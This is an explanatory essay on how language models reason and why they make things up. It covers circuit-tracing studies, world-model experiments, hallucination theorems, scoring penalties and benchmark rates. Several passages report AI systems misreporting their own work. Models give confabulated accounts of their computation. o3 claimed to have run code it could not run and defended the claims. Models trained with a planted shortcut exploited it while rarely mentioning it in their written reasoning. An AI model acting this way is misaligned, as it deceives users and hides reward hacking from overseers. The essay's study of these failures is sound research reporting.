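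Whether any of this amounts to reasoning in general depends partly on the definition. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a "novel" goal. An unpublished physics problem is novel in the sense that its answer is not in any paper. A critic can object that adapting a known calculation isn't novel enough, and Chandra and colleagues describe their own problems as "turn-the-crank" research. The AI-written proofs of open problems in mathematics meet a stricter standard of novelty, but a proof of one theorem is poor evidence of how reliably the same model handles an unfamiliar tax question.

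The physicists conclude more narrowly from Astra's score that some models may already surpass the best human researchers at concrete calculations, even in specialized fields. But a physicist must first propose a theory, choose a question about it and turn that question into a calculation. As of October 2026, the physicists knew of no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics that AI agents had made on their own.

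## What models compute and what they say they did

Perturbation tests infer a model's method from its answers. Researchers can also look for the method in the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, or ask the model how it got there. In one well-studied case, a model was asked how it had solved an addition problem, and it described a method that researchers could not find in its computations.

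### How researchers trace a computation

Developers can read every number inside their own model, but there is no record of what each number represents. Anthropic admits in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between tokens, and artificial neurons (simple units that each output a number) process the information at each token. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each one typically responds to several unrelated things. A likely reason is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share them.

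In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a replacement for a language model's neurons that imitates what they do. The replacement consists of features, units that are usually inactive and often respond to one recognizable thing, such as the state of Texas or a number ending in 5. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it. A circuit is a group of connected features that together perform part of the model's computation. For a given prompt, the method calculates how much each active feature raised or lowered the others and the final output. Researchers then remove the weak connections until they can understand what is left.

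The result describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers strengthen or weaken features in the original and check whether the output changes as predicted.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, using 30 million features. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". When the team suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", so it was using the state to find the capital. But there was also a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which looks like a memorized shortcut, so reasoning and recall both appear to have contributed to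 the answer. Such combinations may be common, since almost every prompt the team studied showed several mechanisms working in parallel.

The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the published examples are the successes. Even in those, the team says it found only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word of the prompt and not another. The examples are good evidence that a mechanism exists in Claude 3.5 Haiku but poor evidence of how often it operates, and a current model such as Claude Fable 5.2 may work differently.

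### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59 correctly without writing any steps. Lindsey and colleagues found that it uses two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum using features that respond to rough quantities, such as a number near 36 plus a number near 60, and lead to "the sum is near 92". The other finds the last digit exactly. One of its features responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and leads to "the sum ends in 5".

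The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. In this simplified picture, the rough estimate can be off by up to four in either direction and the answer will still be right.

The last-digit path uses a memorized table, as a schoolchild does when adding. But the table needs only 100 entries, one for each pair of last digits, and it works for sums that were not in the model's training data, so the path is a procedure and not just pattern matching.

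The same "6 plus 9" feature was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. One example was a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict when an observation would end if it started at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes. The feature also helped the model predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes count up from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the team replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with a "9 plus 9" feature, the predicted year changed to 1998. The swap should not have had that effect if the model had simply memorized the citation.

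The team then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the trace of this conversation showed the same rough-size and last-digit features as before. The model had learned to add through whatever adjustments improved its predictions. It had learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, and nothing in training required those explanations to match how it actually added.

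The model's explanation that it added 36 and 59 by carrying is a confabulation, but the steps it gives do prove that the sum is 95. A student can use them to check the answer. An engineer who used them to predict which sums the model will get wrong would mistakenly look for carrying errors.

### Familiar names and invented facts

Tracing also suggests how a model comes to make up an answer instead of indicating that it has none. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the sport played by Michael Batkin, a name the model did not recognize. The model completed it with "Pickleball", which is a reasonable way to continue the text because such a sentence nearly always ends with a sport. When the team put the same question to the model in its role as an assistant, it responded with an apology and a statement that it could find no record of such a person.

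The apology came from a group of "can't answer" features, which the conversational format seems to activate, so the model declines questions by default. If a question mentions someone the model has information about, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features and the model answers.

To test this, the team activated the "known answer" features while the model processed the question about Batkin. The model then output names of sports, apparently at random and including chess, instead of an apology. Suppressing the same features during the question about Jordan sometimes led to hedged answers, with words such as "Hypothetical".

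Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the team generally had to push features far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects. The proposed mechanism is probably real but only part of the explanation.

The model can answer wrongly when it recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact requested. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the team suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It declined without any suppression when asked about Josh Batson, a researcher on the project whose name it apparently did not recognize.

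So the switch seems to depend on whether the model recognizes the name, which is an unreliable guide to whether it has the fact. If other models work the same way, they should make up the most about moderately famous people and subjects, whose names appear often enough in the training data to turn off the default but with few details. A handful of prompts can't establish this, but they are evidence against the idea that a model has no internal signal of its own ignorance. Claude 3.5 Haiku had such a signal, and it was sometimes switched off by mistake.

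### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A model can also make excellent predictions while missing, or appearing to miss, the law behind them. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained only to predict orbits would also learn Newton's force law.

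Researchers trained a transformer, the design that language models use, with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. When it predicted positions one step ahead, its mean squared error was about 1/6,000 of the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and had a program search for a formula that matched its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. Three did not include distance, and one made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which makes no physical sense. The task was feasible, because a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law.

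When researchers took a model trained on the board game Othello and trained it to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. This suggests that the model had kept only as much information about the board as was needed to predict moves.

The same study included a small test of three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the other 440. Most of the results were poor, although the models' training data surely includes Newton's law many times over. But the prompt described the forces only as "outcomes", so the models first had to guess what the numbers represented. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on research calculations in physics also makes it doubtful that this result applies to current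 models.

#### Two replies

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the extra training destroyed the physics it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the model unchanged, fitting only a linear formula to estimate the force from the model's internal numbers. On 50 unfamiliar sets of orbits, the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 after the full extra training. The extra training data contained only one value for the mass of the star, and training on it had weakened the model's record of speed and distance.

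The extra training can also make a model look better than it was. In a simulation of exploding stars, the original models predicted badly, and linear readings of their internal values correlated with the quantity of interest at about 0.2 at best. Extra training raised the correlation to 0.71 because the model learned the answer during the test.

A linear reading shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Vafa and colleagues had made this point about such readings in general, but they were asking what a model does when it has to learn something new. Both sides could be right, because a model could contain a usable trace of gravity and lose it as soon as someone trains it on a related task. A physicist who wanted to build on that model would still have a problem.

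Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the original set-up, which cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. At the start of training, two neighboring positions were therefore as unrelated as two random words. The model never accurately learned which bins were next to each other, so it could hardly find a law that depends on distance.

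Liu and colleagues used ordinary continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to keep errors from building up. What the model learned depended on how many earlier positions it was given. With 100, it encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit) and the force only roughly (about 0.9). With two, it encoded the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse roughly. Two positions are enough to predict the orbit with Newton's laws because they give the planet's location and velocity, and the force then determines the next position.

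The model that fitted ellipses predicted better, so predictive accuracy alone did not favor Newton's laws. The two replies also disagree less than they appear to. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of about 0.83, so Internò and colleagues may have found the kind of approximate information about force that an ellipse-fitting model contains anyway.

Fitting ellipses is a real method that works for planets the model has never seen, but it would fail for a spacecraft that fires its engine halfway round its orbit. We therefore can't tell from accurate predictions of ordinary orbits whether a model has learned to fit ellipses or has learned the method that would also work for the spacecraft.

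### Whether written reasoning causes the answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its addition after giving the answer, so the explanation could not have produced that answer. Reasoning models write their steps first, and the steps can influence the answer. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

In "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions the clues they use. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a clue to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored it. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the clue was there, the clue was very probably the reason. In those cases, Claude's written reasoning mentioned the clue 25% of the time on average, and R1's did 39% of the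 time.

Researchers trained models on tasks with a planted shortcut that earned full marks for a wrong answer. The models learned to take the shortcut on more than 99% of the problems, but in most of the settings they mentioned it in their written reasoning less than 2% of the time. In those settings, a supervisor relying on the reasoning would have missed almost every use of the shortcut.

These rates probably exaggerate the problem for harder work. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it may be unable to do a long calculation without writing out the intermediate results. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Both models also date from early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

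Lindsey and colleagues traced examples of Claude 3.5 Haiku describing its own computation accurately and inaccurately. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model computed the square root of 64, as it said in its written steps. When a problem required the cosine of 23,423, which it could not work out directly, it claimed to have used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the trace showed no sign of a calculation, though the method could have missed one.

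In a third example, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model had to find a cosine and then multiply it by 5, so it divided 4 by 5 and reported a cosine of 0.8. When the team changed the suggested answer, the model's written working changed to fit it. The true cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians, so a reader checking roughly might well have accepted the invented value.

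#### Corrupting the steps

Researchers can also test whether written steps matter by changing them. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) asked 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to finish partly written solutions to grade-school word problems. They altered the solutions in five ways and tested each alteration on 100 problems.

In one problem, a gamer joins nine groups with four other players each, and the altered solution gives 9 × 4 as 15. Arithmetic errors like this reduced the small models' accuracy by 50% to 60%, so those models were clearly using the written steps. Larger models' accuracy fell much less.

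The larger models' scores are harder to interpret. If a model points out that 9 × 4 is 36 and goes on to the right answer, 33, its reasoning is both correct and faithful. Another model might leave the 15 uncorrected and still answer 33, in which case it must have reached the answer in a way its written working doesn't show. Both get full marks for robustness, but the second model's working would mislead anyone who read it.

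Some of the other changes left the mathematics correct. One solution gave a jogger's total time in seconds although the question asked for hours, and changes of this kind lowered the accuracy of even mid-sized models by more than 5%. With 100 problems, that may be only five or six answers. Irrelevant remarks reduced accuracy by between 0% and 6%, but the published example keeps the full solution, including the final answer, so the model had little left to get wrong.

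### Reports of actions that never happened

A model can also falsely claim to have done something outside its own text. In April 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. The model had no tool for running code, but it often claimed to have run Python programs. When testers questioned this, it sometimes defended the claim with details, such as that it had used a 2021 MacBook Pro. In one conversation it gave a number and said a program had checked that it was prime. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, the model blamed a copying mistake.

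This is the same kind of confabulation as the claim to have carried the 1, but it is more likely to do harm. People who would check a number they knew a model had guessed probably won't check it if they believe a program tested it.

Transluce suggested that rewarding right answers, as OpenAI did when it trained its o-series models to reason, does little to train a model to admit that it can't do something. It also pointed out that the models had no access to their reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation. When a user asked o3 how it had found a number in an earlier turn, it therefore made up a plausible explanation.

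The released version of OpenAI's o3, a model no longer in production, could run Python, so some of its claims to have done so were true. Access to Python removed one cause of false reports but made the remaining false reports harder for users to spot.

OpenAI reported in its launch post for GPT-5, in August 2025, that the model made deceptive statements less often than o3. In a large sample representing real ChatGPT conversations, the company found such statements in 4.8% of o3's responses and in 2.1% of the responses GPT-5 gave after reasoning, which is still about one in 48. When testers removed the images from questions about charts, o3 still answered confidently 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

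False reports of actions are fairly easy to detect. The harness around a coding assistant normally records every program it runs, so a user can compare a claim such as "all tests passed" with the log. But no log shows how a model added 36 and 59, and researchers needed a replacement model with 30 million features to find out.

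## Mathematical explanations of why models make things up

Tracing can show how one model came to invent one answer, and mathematics can help explain why models make things up more generally. Even when everything in its training text is true, we should expect a program that learns to predict text to make up isolated facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, at least until developers train it further.

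Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved the original version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, first released in 2023. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended it to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They also argued that the usual way of scoring tests leads models to keep making things up after further training.

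Language models make things up fundamentally because predicting a sentence and asserting it are different tasks. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a post about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because of its reviews. A phone keyboard works well if it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that writes whole posts of this kind from likely words will nearly always describe a meal that didn't happen.

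### From judging statements to producing them

Kalai and colleagues prove that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognizing them. They start with a finite set of plausible statements, of which V are valid and E are errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. They then define a true-or-false test in which half the statements come from the same source as the training text and the other half are random errors. Any language model can be scored on this test because it assigns a probability to every statement. A probability above 1/E counts as "valid", and anything else counts as "error".

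The theorem connects the model's results on this test with the text it produces:

error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgment rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's own output that is false, and the misjudgment rate is the share of test statements it gets wrong. V/E is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates for every right one. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model produces statements above the 1/E threshold and how often those statements occur in real text.

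The proof treats the two kinds of misjudgment separately. One kind is a false statement above the threshold. It makes up more than 1/E of the model's output but only 1/(2E) of the test, so its share of the output is more than twice its share of the test. The other kind is a true statement below the threshold, to which the model gives too low a probability. If δ is zero, the model produces statements from below the threshold exactly as often as they occur in real text. At most V of these statements are true and none has a probability above 1/E, so the true ones make up at most V/E of the model's output and the rest of the statements it produces from below the threshold must be false.

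Suppose the text mentions 1,000 people equally often, and a model has learned 800 of their birthdays but none of the other 200. It produces the 800 correct statements 80% of the time and spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the 73,000 possible statements about the other people. Each of these falls just below the threshold, so the model classifies them all as errors. This is wrong for the 200 true ones, which make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so the misjudgment rate is 10%. With δ at zero, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 20% − 1/364, or 19.7%. The actual rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

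This model gives each date for an unfamiliar person a chance of one in 365, the best anyone could do without more information, so it is not overconfident. The falsehoods arise because the program picks a date at random using those chances and prints it as a statement.

### Facts that appear once

Nobody can directly count the facts that a training text leaves out, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how often they will come up. Imagine ten mentions of birthdays, eight of them Albert Einstein's and one each for two other people. Remove a mention at random and check whether the same birthday still appears elsewhere. In two cases out of ten it does not, so the chance that the next mention concerns somebody new is about 20%. (Ten mentions are far too few for a good estimate, but the method is the same for a billion.)

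The once-seen share therefore estimates how much the model has had no chance to learn. If 20% of birthday mentions in the training text are of birthdays that appear exactly once, a base model, which has learned only to predict text, should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The theorem assumes that questions concern the same people in the same proportions as the training text.

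With 99% probability, a perfectly calibrated model trained on N examples has an error rate of at least the once-seen share minus 2/364 and minus (35 + 6 ln N)/√N. A once-seen share of 20% gives a minimum error rate of 18.9% with a billion examples, but only 7.7% with a million. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm whose error rate comes close to the once-seen share, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum under the same assumptions.

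The bound applies only to arbitrary facts, which can't be predicted from patterns. It doesn't explain errors about national capitals, which appear repeatedly in the text, or about arithmetic, which follows rules. It also doesn't explain invented references, a notorious kind of hallucination. As Kalai and Vempala point out, even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs and in several indexes. A better explanation for invented references may be that a neural network stores many kinds of information in the same parameters, which makes it less reliable than a database of titles.

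A model's design can cause errors too. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model processes the word as a few tokens, not as letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and got the right answer, 1. Real training text also contains falsehoods, which a base model may repeat.

### Calibration, abstention and retrieval

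The bound depends on δ being small, and training to predict text tends to make it so. If a model produces statements above the threshold too often or too rarely, multiplying all their probabilities by a suitable factor would lower the training penalty. Training works to lower that penalty, so it should remove most of the discrepancy. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the base model was well calibrated and further training made it less so.

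A model can avoid all errors by giving up this kind of calibration. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Horokh and Rizzo's (2026) notes on a lecture by Kalai, considers a model that always outputs "I don't know". It never states a falsehood, but its δ is close to 1, so the bound permits an error rate of zero. A model that only repeats statements from its training text can also avoid errors. In the example with 1,000 people, it would output only the 800 known birthdays, which make up 80% of real text. Its δ would be 20 percentage points, enough to reduce the bound to zero.

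Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable, because further training can remove these errors. They describe a simple program that never hallucinates: it answers using a database of questions and answers or a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know." However, their theorem implies that cleaning up the training text and adding examples of "I don't know" would not be enough, because it already assumes error-free text and allows that text to contain such replies.

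With retrieval, a model looks up documents before answering. If a search finds an obituary with the right date, it no longer matters how often that date appeared in training. But some searches find nothing, and the model must then guess or abstain.

### Why guessing survives further training

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, which is more than an abstention earns, however small p is. On 1,000 questions about strangers' birthdays, a model that always names a date will get about 3 right and 997 wrong, while a model that always abstains will score zero.

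Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark scoring favors models that guess, because developers use the scores to choose training data, methods and finished models. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply might get 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply containing hallucinations might get 5 or 6.

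*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the work published in *Nature*, gives an example of a misleading ranking. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and GPT-5-mini got 16.0%. But o4-mini gave wrong answers to 76.8% of the questions, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which left most questions unanswered. o4-mini ranked higher only because it guessed more often. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini came out slightly ahead, by 21.8% to 20.2%.

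This part of the argument is weaker than the theorem about base models. It proves which behavior earns the most points, but not that developers train their models to earn them. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstained on 63.2% of these questions and had lower accuracy as a result, which is evidence that developers don't always do so. Developers can also penalize errors in their own training without waiting for leaderboards to change. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and an explanation that puts much of the blame on tests is convenient for a developer. The explanation may still be largely right, because a company that trains its model to abstain does get lower published scores.

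### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and an abstention zero. A guess with probability p of being right is then worth

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average. Multiplying by 1 − t turns this into p − t, so a guess has positive value exactly when p is greater than t.

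| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Value of a guess at 50% confidence | Value of a guess at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −4 | −1 |

At a threshold of 0.75, a model that is 50% confident has an even chance of gaining one point or losing three, so its guess is worth −1. Under ordinary grading the same guess is worth +0.5. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for this threshold as 2, which would make guessing worthwhile above 67% confidence.)

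Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and the American SAT once did it. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, and that existing benchmarks should adopt this rule instead of leaving it to specialized hallucination tests. If the penalty isn't stated, the best-scoring model will depend on its size, with higher penalties favoring models that answer less often. If the question states the penalty, a single model can do well at every penalty level by adjusting how often it answers.

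The 2026 paper tests the idea on SimpleQA with a safeguard. The model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. The table gives scores without and with the safeguard. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer.

| Model | Accuracy, rule unstated | Net score, rule unstated | Accuracy, rule stated | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
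| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but a developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would have rejected it. Penalizing wrong answers would be enough to change that decision, because the safeguard has the better net score whether or not the prompt states the scoring rule. Stating the rule also makes the safeguard win on accuracy, but that comparison uses a different safeguard. With no penalty there is no reason to abstain, so the researchers replaced the original with a prompt that picked the better of the two answers.

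At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, even though the prompt stated the rule. They would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions, so they answered far too often for penalties that large. Better grading reveals this problem but doesn't fix it. A model also needs a usable signal of its own uncertainty, and tracing of Claude 3.5 Haiku suggested that a familiar name can switch that signal off.

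### What the impossibility theorems prove

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) take a different approach in *Hallucination is Inevitable* and seem to reach a much stronger conclusion. They use the diagonal argument, with which Georg Cantor proved that some infinite sets are larger than others. They number all possible models and all possible questions. They then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than what model 1 outputs, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than what model 2 outputs, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. To make every model wrong infinitely often, they define the correct answer to each question so that it also differs from the outputs of all earlier models. Model 5 then gets question 5 and every later question wrong.

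The theorem is correct, but its "true" answers are true only by definition. It proves that for any model we can invent a set of truths that the model would get wrong. It does not show that birthdays or court decisions form such a set. The argument also covers every computer program that always gives an output, including an ordinary database.

Xu and colleagues also allow only one correct output per question and count any other output as a hallucination, even "I don't know". *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) objects that an abstention is not the true answer but should not simply count as a wrong one. The paper still argues that hallucination is inevitable, because a model has to generalize from what it has seen to a world that keeps producing new cases, and nothing guarantees that the generalization will hold.

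Even an infinite number of failures may not matter in practice. If a model fails on every question after the thousandth on a list, but the chance that anyone asks question k is 1/2ᵏ, the total chance of a failure is 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that suitable training can make the probability of hallucination as small as we like if the data are good and plentiful enough. The paper concludes that the diagonal argument cannot explain the errors that users actually see. But the theorem assumes nothing about the structure of language, so "plentiful enough" could mean examples of nearly every question that people are likely to ask. No real training text comes close to that for rare facts, which are the facts the once-seen bound applies to.

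Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, write that "hallucination-free LLMs are mathematically impossible". Their argument relies partly on the halting problem, the task of telling whether any given program will eventually stop. Turing proved that no algorithm can solve it in every case. Their argument assumes that the model must answer yes or no. A model that is allowed to say it cannot tell does not have to guess, although it will leave some questions unanswered.

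### Error rate and breadth

A model could avoid errors by repeating one true fact forever, so a useful theory must also consider how much a model can say. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies this trade-off in a game where a language is an infinite set of allowed strings. An opponent secretly picks a language from a known collection and reveals one of its strings each turn. An algorithm must respond with an allowed string that the opponent has not yet revealed. The algorithm's hallucination rate is the long-run share of turns on which it fails, and its breadth is the share of the language that it eventually produces.

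Earlier work settled the case of countable collections, whose languages we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. For these, an algorithm can stop making errors after some finite time and still produce half the language. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because the opponent may reveal the other half first. Panigrahi and colleagues study larger, uncountable collections. They show that for every error rate above zero, there is a collection that some algorithm can handle at that rate but none can handle at a lower one. They prove a similar result for every combination of such an error rate and a breadth of up to one half.

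These results suggest asking what hallucination rate and breadth a given task allows, rather than whether hallucination is inevitable. They have little bearing on actual chatbots. Any collection of languages that finite rules can describe is countable, and the unavoidable error rates arise only for uncountable collections. Even for countable collections, the favorable result doesn't limit how long errors may last.

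One of the paper's observations does apply in practice. An algorithm can have a low hallucination rate even if most of its distinct outputs are false, as long as it repeats the true ones often enough. A chatbot that mostly gets popular questions, for example, could have a low overall error rate and still be wrong about most obscure subjects.

### Objections and adoption

Better knowledge may matter more than better grading. In the SimpleQA experiment, Gemini 3 Pro had a higher net score without the safeguard than any of the other three models had with it. The comparison was not controlled, but the result fits the point that a model that has the answer doesn't need to guess or abstain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer. Both points can be true, and their relative importance depends on how many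 of a user's questions have no available answer.

Penalties also do little to prevent confident mistakes. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that models give wrong answers by reproducing common misconceptions as well as by guessing at random. A model that is 95% confident in a myth will answer even at a confidence threshold of 0.9.

Models that abstain also withhold some answers that would have been right. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction to abstain when evidence was missing eliminated hallucinations by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on a 50-item test, but the models also declined 10% of the answerable items. GPT-5-mini withheld far more wrong answers than right ones on SimpleQA. When prompted to guess, it answered a further 61.7% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points while its error rate rose by 55.9, or about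 one right answer for every ten wrong ones. Abstaining is better in that case for someone checking a drug dose, but perhaps not for someone who wants ideas to look up.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test that states one is somewhat artificial. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) instead tests commercial retrieval systems without telling them that each error loses four points. This measures how the systems behave as sold, but not whether they can adjust to different stakes.

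The proposal has been only partly adopted so far. Kalai and colleagues report that Anthropic has used a net score with a one-point penalty, which makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, and Artificial Analysis penalizes wrong answers in its AA-Omniscience test. Researchers have also tried stating the penalty in the prompt. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), they told 11 leading models that a wrong answer would lose them up to 100 points. At 100 points, answering is worthwhile only above 99% confidence. There has been little visible progress on the larger change, rewriting the rules of the main benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it still reported hallucinations from a separate internal test, which Kalai and colleagues had argued was not enough.

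## How often models make things up in tests

Published hallucination rates for a single model can range from a few percent to more than half. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a rate of 4.2% from an internal test, a figure that Forlini saw change to 2% and back. Six days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for the same model. OpenAI has released too little about its test for outsiders to reconcile the two figures. Both could be right, because a hallucination rate is one count divided by another, and testers choose what to count for each.

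### One model, four rates

OpenAI's older GPT-5 is a clearer example because researchers have explained how they tested it. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of about 1% for GPT-5 models on a test called LongFact and reports a far higher rate on its own test, HalluHard. The AA-Omniscience rate comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), and the SimpleQA rate comes from the experiment in which Kalai and colleagues tested penalties for wrong answers.

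| Test | What testers count | What they divide by | Rate for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Unsupported claims | All claims in long answers | About 1% |
| SimpleQA | Wrong answers | All questions | About 44% |
| HalluHard | Unsupported claims (in coding, answers with invented code) | All checkable claims (in coding, all answers) | 65% |
| AA-Omniscience | Wrong answers | All responses that were not correct | 81% |

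The tests also differ in difficulty. LongFact's questions cover subjects that are well documented on the web, while Jackson and colleagues made sure that their questions were hard for current models.

The same output can have very different error rates depending on whether a test counts false claims or answers that contain them. Suppose a model writes answers of 50 claims each, and 1% of the claims are false. If the errors are independent, 39% of the answers contain at least one false claim (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). A company could still truthfully advertise an error rate of 1%.

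### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis released in November 2025, tests what a model can recall without tools or documents. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources. The model's instructions are to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

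A second model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, then

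accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The index is therefore the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed Claude Fable 5.1 with 67% accuracy and an index of 43, so the model answered about 24% of the questions wrong. Of the 33 questions in every 100 that it didn't get right, it answered about 24 wrong, a hallucination rate of about 73%, and abstained or was partially correct on the other nine.

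The 73% figure for Fable 5.1 measures how often the model answers wrongly when it should have held back, not how much of what it says is false. Of its 91 definite answers to these questions, 24 were wrong, or about 26%, which is the more relevant figure for someone who has just received a definite answer. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which add up to more than 100% and so can't be shares of the same total.

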